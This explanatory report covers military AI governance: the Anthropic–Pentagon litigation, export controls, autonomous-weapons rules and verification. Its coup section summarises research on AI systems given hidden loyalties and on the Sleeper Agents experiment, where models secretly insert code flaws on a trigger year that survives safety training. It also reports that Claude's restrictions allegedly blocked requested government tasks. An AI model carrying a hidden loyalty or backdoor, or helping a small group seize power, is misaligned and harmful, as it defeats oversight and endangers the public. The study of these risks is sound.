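| Ruling | 27 August 2026: label struck down | 25 September 2026: label upheld by two votes to one |
| Finding on free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted over a contract term, not over speech |

Judge Lin found that the government's case relied entirely on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic supplied evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also cannot see what soldiers ask Claude, so it had no technical means of enforcing its two bans. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could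 not trust Anthropic, a claim it based partly on the company's statements to the press.

Lin also noted that the government kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat, and that from April it discussed using Mythos, the company's new model for finding software flaws. News reports said the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy Mythos. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that it may not impose sweeping penalties on a supplier for criticising it. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

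The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result four weeks later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, used a dictionary meaning of "manipulate", to arrange or control skilfully. On that reading, a supplier can count as a risk without a bad motive, because what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had examined one such incident, at a public health agency, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

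The judges disagreed less about the technology than it first appears, because Lin was considering a model already in use, which stays the same until someone replaces it, while Katsas was considering the longer term. The Pentagon will want new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that the military cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct. Lin responded to the longer-term worry by saying that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it. That safeguard depends on having enough time for testing, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days.

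The two rulings are compatible, because the 2018 law has a broader definition and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Anthropic would almost certainly have lost its contract for refusing the Pentagon's terms even if Amodei had never given an interview. But Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as raising the risk. The refusal may explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but the punishment went much further than that, and Anthropic's public criticism helps explain why.

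Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, such as a foreign spy agency hiding a flaw in a router, and not at a company openly enforcing its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between obeying the Secretary and being officially designated a security threat. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint on behalf of contractors generally. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity. By contrast, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

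On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. The petition was still pending in late November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force at the start of December.

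### How dependent was the Pentagon?

In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reports that the removal was still unfinished on 10 September, when Michael told reporters it was on track to end that month. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it finished. It missed its own deadline even though the Secretary fully supported the removal and several rival suppliers were eager for the work. A smaller country with one supplier would be in a far weaker position.

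Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a company can limit a state's choices without intending harm. The company can build refusals into a model, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It may be the only party that understands why the model refused a request. Officers may gradually adapt their habits to whatever the model does well. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or left. They propose that the state own the software that assigns tasks, keeps logs and requires human approval, and treat commercial models as replaceable parts behind it.

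The proposal is untested, but it is sensible engineering and would have made the move away from Claude easier. It protects the state from the company but does not protect the public, because a government that can swap models within hours can also replace one that refuses an abusive order. Logs kept by the military help protect the public only if Congress, the courts or independent inspectors can read them.

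### Early access and export controls

The government also has power over models it does not buy. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

- Officials design a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems.
- The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
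- Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House withdrew it after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

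Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Export controls normally require a company to get permission before it supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. They are powerful against an online service because a company that can't reliably identify its users may have to shut everyone out. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

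*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concluded that the result is licensing in practice. Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it acts and is punished if it doesn't. The June order made asking voluntary, but the export controls showed what the government could do to a company that released a model it disliked. After watching a competitor lose its best products for 19 days, a company has good reason to get officials' approval before a launch, whatever the order says about licensing.

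One withdrawal and one request do not yet amount to a system, and most AI models face no such scrutiny. But the arrangement is worse than a formal licence in one respect, because a licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, while the NSA's test is secret. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, had already reported in August that the White House was planning secret safety measures with companies and that some lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc".

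OpenAI limited a release even though it had agreed to work with the Pentagon, which suggests that officials were at least partly worried about the models themselves. But because Anthropic was suing the government at the time, the withdrawal could still look like revenge. A published procedure would let companies and voters see why officials acted.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

So far the question has been whether the state or the company controls the system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more worried about a small group inside either one. They set out their argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought:

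1. Nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep services running, and any of them may refuse or warn others.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of these people. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally.
3. A developer could also build in a loyalty that nobody else knows about. Such a system would behave normally in tests and turn on its users later. If AI helps to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
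4. Even without an army of machines, a few people with sole access to the best AI could gain a large advantage in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to take power gradually.

Some coups have failed partly because the forces they relied on refused to cooperate. In April 1961, French generals in Algiers rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle. Many of their conscripts heard him on transistor radios and refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat a coup in Moscow.

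A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to meet a refusal, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. If machines replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent.

Real soldiers do not decide independently, and one refusal rarely stops an army. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors removed him and his army went in under another commander. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Human refusal is therefore a less dependable check than the calculation implies. But if Singh is right, even a modest force of obedient machines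 could make a plotter look likely to win and lead human soldiers to join.

The idea of secret loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide a simple trigger from ordinary tests, but not that a model could hold a loyalty for years, recognise the right moment and help carry out a coup.

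The second step is unlikely for now because armies still depend on people. Maven proposes targets, but it cannot arrest a senator or guard a television station. Drones need crews to launch, arm and repair them. A coup of this kind would require large numbers of robots that work without human help, and factories would take years to build them even if the software were ready sooner. But governments sign contracts and set command rules long before the machines arrive. The fourth step does not depend on robots and could come earlier.

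More hopefully, machines could be better than people at refusing wrongful orders. A conscript may shoot at a crowd because he fears the officer standing behind him, and a well-trained model would not have that fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that obey the law and will not help anyone stage a coup. They also want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers so that one corrupted model could not control them all.

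This proposal raises the same problem as the Anthropic dispute. A model that can refuse an illegal order could also refuse a legal one by mistake, and the appeals court gave weight to Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A narrow rule would reduce the conflict. A model might follow doubtful orders against a foreign army, since commanders and courts can review those orders, but refuse to help anyone use force against the country's own legislature or courts. Armed forces could test such a rule in exercises, and it would barely limit them in a foreign war.

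### Would augmented soldiers be easier to control?

Augmentation could weaken the same check without replacing human soldiers. A drug or stimulator that dulled fear or sympathy might make soldiers less likely to disobey. A commander who controlled the supply of a drug, or the software in an implant, would also have power over anyone who depended on it. Monitoring alone might be enough to discourage refusal. If soldiers believed that a headset could detect hesitation, they might stop sharing their doubts with one another, and refusals often begin with those conversations.

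The technology offers little support for the more alarming versions of this worry. Existing headsets detect tiredness and lapses of attention, not political opinions. A government that wanted to find disloyal officers would learn far more by having AI read their messages. The stimulants that armed forces issue keep people awake, and nothing in the trials suggests they make anyone obedient. Monitoring could also protect a democracy by exposing plotters, depending on who reads the data.

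Augmented soldiers would remain a better safeguard than machines as long as they could still think and talk freely. The French committee's ban on augmentations that affect a soldier's free will in deciding to fire helps preserve this freedom, although it was written to protect soldiers and civilians in war. Armed forces could also allow commanders to use fatigue data to decide when soldiers need rest, but forbid them from using it to judge loyalty.

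### Three ways to organise development

How much power any one group holds depends partly on who builds the most capable systems. Governments could keep buying them from private companies, build them with companies and allies, or take charge of development.

| Arrangement | Who decides on uses | Main outside check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private supply with contract limits | The government, within terms the company accepts | The company can refuse to supply | A rival can take its place, and executives answer to few people |
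| Allied public–private partnership | Several governments and companies | Partners can object or leave | Decisions are slow, and allies must trust one another |
| State-run project | The national leadership | Congress, the courts and staff who refuse | Secrecy and a single chain of command |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), expected some form of state-led project by 2027 or 2028. He pictured a few hundred leading researchers at a secure site, with AI and cloud companies acting like defence contractors. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He also thought it was madness to leave superintelligence to a company's chief executive, who would face few checks, when the American state had a chain of command, courts and a constitution more than two centuries old.

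His point about chief executives is sound, and *AI-Enabled Coups* also treats them as possible coup plotters. But constitutional checks depend on people who can find out what the government is doing and refuse to go along with it. Very few members of Congress knew what the original Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A similarly secret project, staffed increasingly by AI, would escape much of the oversight Aschenbrenner relies on.

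In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join and to keep the rules. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than one run by a company or a single country. He assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that his case would be much weaker otherwise.

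A partnership offers the best protection against a coup, because a plotter would have to deceive or control several governments. However, if it absorbed every private project, nobody outside it would have a comparable model to detect a hidden loyalty or counter an attack. Belfield also wrote when Washington and its allies were cooperating closely on AI safety, and he expected the partnership to take years or decades. Private supply protects secrets from foreign spies least well, but it allows several companies with similar models to check one another.

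### Who should set the limits?

The democratic case for leaving these decisions to the government is strong. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Suppliers of steel and aircraft do not choose a country's wars, and few people would want them to. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. People who now admire one company's judgement might also object to another company's. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His refusal limited the operations of an elected government that was defending itself against an invasion.

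In a democracy, the government includes the legislature and the courts as well as the executive. When the Pentagon demands all lawful uses, it is demanding everything that Congress has not yet forbidden, and Congress has barely begun to consider what AI makes possible. Until it does, a supplier's refusal can draw public attention to what the law doesn't cover. Refusal is also a mild form of resistance, because the government can still buy elsewhere. Lin relied on this distinction when she held that the attempt to punish Anthropic, which had offered to leave quietly, was unlawful.

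Contract limits are nevertheless a poor long-term safeguard. Google and OpenAI both loosened their rules on military work when it suited them, and other suppliers took over Anthropic's business within months. Executives write the limits in private and can change them without asking anyone. Limits set by Congress would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and would have the democratic authority that Anthropic's terms lacked. Someone outside the chain of command would have to enforce them, which is difficult when the Pentagon will not say who runs Maven.

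## Which rules bind military and national security use?

The main AI-specific laws exempt military use, so armed forces are bound mostly by older weapons treaties and their own rules. The treaties impose real duties, but few let outsiders inspect software or soldiers' implants. In November 2026, governments failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The US Congress has started to turn some of the Pentagon's rules into law, but its most detailed proposals have not yet become law.

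### What the exemptions leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first broad law on AI, excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor uses them (Article 2(3)). Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still comply with the Act for the hospitals. If an army lent a targeting system to the police, the police would have to make sure that it complied.

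The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in the same year. The convention does not cover national defence. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

Research sometimes excludes military use too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and foreign experts, acknowledges that military uses are an important part of AI safety but does not examine them. Its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba and several Chinese state bodies, which may have found civilian risks easier to discuss. Even for civilian AI, fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses,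 so armed forces in most of those countries have no such arrangements to copy.

Governments have serious reasons for these exemptions. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the EU may not have had the power to regulate it. The Act's preamble also says that international law is better suited to regulating the use of lethal force. Some of the Act's duties, such as registering high-risk systems in a public database, would also be hard to reconcile with secrecy.

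The argument from international law works best for weapons in wartime. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it does not govern an intelligence agency that uses AI to search the records of its own country's citizens in peacetime. Human rights law does apply there, but it has few rules on testing software. "National security" is also vague, and a government could classify the monitoring of protesters under it.

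Secrecy is a good reason to keep civilian inspectors away from some systems, but those systems should still be inspected. After a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry blamed serious failures in the way Britain checked its military aircraft. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, whose staff regulate military flying and don't report to the commanders who need the aircraft. A similar body could inspect military AI without publishing the weaknesses it finds.

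### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is the treaty duty that best fits new military technology. It requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including China and Russia, but the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not. The Pentagon has nevertheless reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

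Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to conduct these reviews systematically. If a government skipped a review or got one badly wrong, outsiders would probably find out only through a leak or an investigation after an unlawful attack.

Whether a brain–computer interface needs a review depends on what it does. If an implant fires a machine gun or a headset directs armed drones, lawyers should review it together with the weapon. But a nerve stimulator that helps trainees in a classroom and a headband that detects fatigue are probably not means of warfare. Stimulant tablets wouldn't normally need a review either, because armed forces don't use them against the enemy. The duty to review therefore excludes nearly all the augmentations that soldiers use today.

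A more useful test would be whether a device or drug changes how someone decides to attack. That would cover the subconscious firing system that Koecke considers unlawful and a drug that made soldiers markedly more aggressive, but not headphones that prompt a pilot to take a break.

Decision-support software raises the same difficulty. Maven proposes targets but does not fire at them, so a government could argue that it is not a weapon. Updates add to the problem because a new language model may behave quite differently from the one it replaces, whereas a shell that lawyers reviewed in 2020 behaves much the same today. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new models, its lawyers will have to repeat their work several times a year or rely on tests of a version no longer in use.

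### Drugs and agents that act on the brain

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons, including those that only incapacitate people temporarily. The ban covers a gas that puts enemy soldiers to sleep, but not the modafinil that an air force gives its own pilots, because the modafinil is not used as a weapon.

The convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which once left room for argument about whether that included drugs that act on the brain. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the aerosol. In 2021 the convention's members decided by majority vote, with Russia voting against, that law enforcement does not justify the use of such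 drugs in aerosol form.

This convention has the strongest enforcement of any treaty discussed here. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none ever has. A small laboratory working on a new sedative would also be much harder to find than a factory making tonnes of nerve agent.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban covers natural substances that regulate mood or sleep if someone makes them as weapons. The convention is less clear about a virus that carries a genetic change into a country's own soldiers. The soldiers are not under attack, but a government might struggle to describe a programme to make better fighters as peaceful.

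The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its size mainly from defectors. Neither convention covers electrical, magnetic or ultrasonic stimulation, so only the general law of war would restrict a device that disabled people by those means.

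### Export controls and UNESCO's recommendation

Export controls govern what leaves a country, so they don't restrict what its own armed forces do. In October 2021 the US Commerce Department asked companies and researchers whether it should control exports of brain–computer interfaces. Among other things, it asked whether the interfaces could give an adversary a military advantage. The department does not appear to have adopted a control specific to the technology since then.

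The US Commerce Department has instead restricted exports to particular buyers. In December 2021 it did so for China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, accusing them of supporting military uses that included "purported brain-control weaponry". It did not publish evidence that such a weapon existed. An American company that supplied the academy without a licence would break the law, and officials might detect this through shipping records or checks on the buyer.

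Export controls that list a buyer are cruder than those that list a technology, but they do less harm to medicine. A broad control on brain-computer interfaces could delay trials for paralysed patients abroad, and it might do little to hold back China, which has its own implant companies and can read the published research. However, a listed buyer can evade the control by ordering through another company.

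UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation addresses all member states but does not legally bind them. It gives detailed advice on civilian uses in areas such as health care, schools, workplaces and consumer products, but has no equivalent guidance for armed forces.

Some of the civilian advice would also be useful to armed forces. UNESCO warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile staff, and wants explicit consent. An air force could apply the same limits to its headsets that monitor fatigue. Nobody could take it to court under the recommendation for ignoring the advice, because UNESCO relies on members to report on themselves. The United States has also announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

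### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense wrote the most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive applies throughout the department, from design and testing to use in combat, and covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

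The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon may build such a weapon if senior officials approve it before formal development and again before troops receive it. Some weapons do not need this approval, including guns that defend a ship against sudden missile attacks under an operator's supervision.

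NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe how the Pentagon has operated so far, but it is more than the directive requires.

On 5 June President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update it and required him to review it every year. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. The memorandum is separate from the order on early access to frontier models that Trump signed three days earlier.

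The memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance listed forbidden uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump's version has no comparable list, though it forbids unlawful surveillance and requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

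The memorandum's most specific penalties apply to suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if it reports this to the White House. But a commander who broke the policy would answer only to superiors, because the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

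Senator Ruben Gallego wanted to know how the revision would affect safeguards. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or kill civilians. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit such incidents to persuade allies to close their bases to American forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and later studied automation bias, was less worried about the new revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons but thought Congress should require human judgement by law.

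The directive's larger weakness is its scope. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. Public accounts do not establish whether AI contributed. Even if software had proposed the school as a target, the directive would probably not have applied, because a pilot dropping an ordinary guided bomb is not using an autonomous weapon.

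*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should also count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants updated definitions, because officials and experts disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The CSIS proposal would bring much of Maven's work under review, but it would need a clear boundary because maps and translation programs also help to select targets. Reviewing any program that proposes or ranks targets would cover the riskiest uses without delaying every office tool.

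### What Congress has added

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 put a small part of this system into law. The directive allows senior officials to waive its reviews when the military need is urgent. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the act requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the length of the waiver. The act also requires the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing AI models and to set up a committee on the most advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence.

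The notice requirement could expose a habit of skipping reviews, but Congress learns of each waiver only afterwards. If officials decide that a weapon does not need a review, Congress may learn nothing, because there is no waiver to report.

A Senate committee proposed much more in its draft of the 2027 act. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the directive's reviews into law and specify what human judgement requires. Operators would need enough data to supervise a system, a way to stop it and a manual fallback. The system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets.

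The records would be especially useful because, after a mistaken strike, investigators could check what the software proposed and what information it had, without relying on an officer's memory. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. But much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion and fewer specific instructions.

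*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would apply mainly to suppliers of frontier models with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, how they protect them, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

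Companies would have seven days to report dangerous flaws or worrying behaviour, starting when they discovered that the problem was "material". A company that was slow to reach that judgement could therefore delay its report without missing the deadline. The bill covers the supplier's security and the model's behaviour, but not a commander's misuse of a sound model.

| American rule | Status | Who must comply | How a breach would come to light |
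|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force; revision ordered in June 2026 | Pentagon personnel | Internal reviews and inspectors |
| Notice of waivers | Law | Secretary of Defense | The Pentagon tells Congress |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Committee text, June 2026 | The Pentagon | Test office, failure database and targeting records |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed in October 2026 | Large AI contractors | The companies' own reports |

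All four depend heavily on an organisation reporting its own failures. The Senate draft comes closest to an independent check because the test office does not develop or buy the weapons it examines, but the office is still part of the Pentagon.

### Declarations between governments

The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing governments promised to test military AI, review its legality, train its users to recognise automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments joined in November 2023 omitted this.

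The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. A government that broke its promises would face embarrassment at most, and only if the breach were discovered. The declaration has still given allied officials a common list of precautions, which is useful when they buy the same systems.

Support for such promises has weakened. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a document from an earlier summit. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its declaration of 20 principles, and that the United States and China both declined. The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They were voluntary, so the US refusal suggests that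 its government had become unwilling to make even modest public commitments.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

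The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The parties instead told a group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Once the experts finish, the parties are to decide whether the instrument should be binding.

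Officials and campaigners judged the result very differently. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the result as a glass either half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

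The new mandate could help, since a finished text is easier to adopt than an idea. But the same governments can block it again in 2028, and the experts drafting the text know this. The talks have not yet created any new duty.

As Russia argues, existing law applies to autonomous weapons. It forbids attacks that target civilians or can't distinguish them from fighters. But it doesn't specify how long a weapon may search for targets on its own, how large an area it may search, or whether it may attack people at all. A treaty could set these limits, so that officers would know before an attack whether a weapon was allowed.

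### Verifying missiles, models and soldiers

Arms control works best when inspectors can count or measure what a treaty limits. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the very similar SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, so they did not need to open the missile or trust their hosts' description of it. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, which produced different neutron patterns.

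No comparable measurement exists for a dangerous AI model. Inspectors could check that a file of weights is identical to one they had approved, but they would not learn from this how the model behaves when it is given new instructions or connected to a weapon. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the researchers' methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. A state could also show inspectors one model and use another.

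Augmented soldiers would be difficult to inspect for different reasons. A blood test can reveal a recent dose of a stimulant. A scan can reveal an implant, but not whether it treats epilepsy or controls a drone, and a genetic change may be hard to recognise without an earlier sample from the same person. Soldiers could also reasonably refuse to let inspectors examine their bodies.

| | Missile | AI model | Augmented soldier |
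|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Missiles and launchers | Chips and data centres | Implants or drug supplies |
| Difficulty of making another | Needs a factory | A file can be copied in minutes | Easy with a tablet, slow with surgery |
| Civilian twin | Some space rockets | Often the same model | Often the same drug or implant |
| Easiest way to cheat | Hide a missile | Hide a copy or change its instructions | Stop a drug before the test, or claim a medical need |

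Sport already has a system for testing human bodies, but a determined state can go to great lengths to defeat it. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' tainted urine samples for clean ones through a hole in the laboratory wall. Investigators confirmed the scheme only after the laboratory's director fled to the United States. No army has agreed to anything like the testing that athletes accept as a condition of competing.

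Good verification technology cannot save an agreement that governments no longer want. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019. Although the United States and Russia knew how to count each other's missiles, New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Ways to close the gap

Belfield proposed in 2024 to regulate the chips that frontier models need, since inspectors can't easily regulate the models. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check how each country supervised its developers. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The concentrated supply chain makes this more plausible. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control.

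Auditors could also check for undeclared training without seeing anyone's data. In one method that Belfield describes, they would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be in use for a secret training run. Suppose a country secretly uses 10,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, and all 10,000 would fail the challenge. If auditors tested just 50 chips, they would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>) of finding at least one of the 10,000. But they could not test smuggled chips that were missing from the register.

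Such audits would detect the training of a new model more easily than its conversion to military use. Belfield mentions a common regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, 30,000 chips would need about three months to reach it. If adapting the finished model for targeting took 1 per cent as much computing, 1,000 chips could do it in about a month. The adaptation would be far easier to hide among ordinary commercial work.

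The politics have also become harder since 2024. Belfield relied partly on American reporting requirements that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Washington has since allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. The nuclear model also has an exemption, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agency with the same exemption could supervise civilian laboratories everywhere and still miss the military projects of the strongest states.

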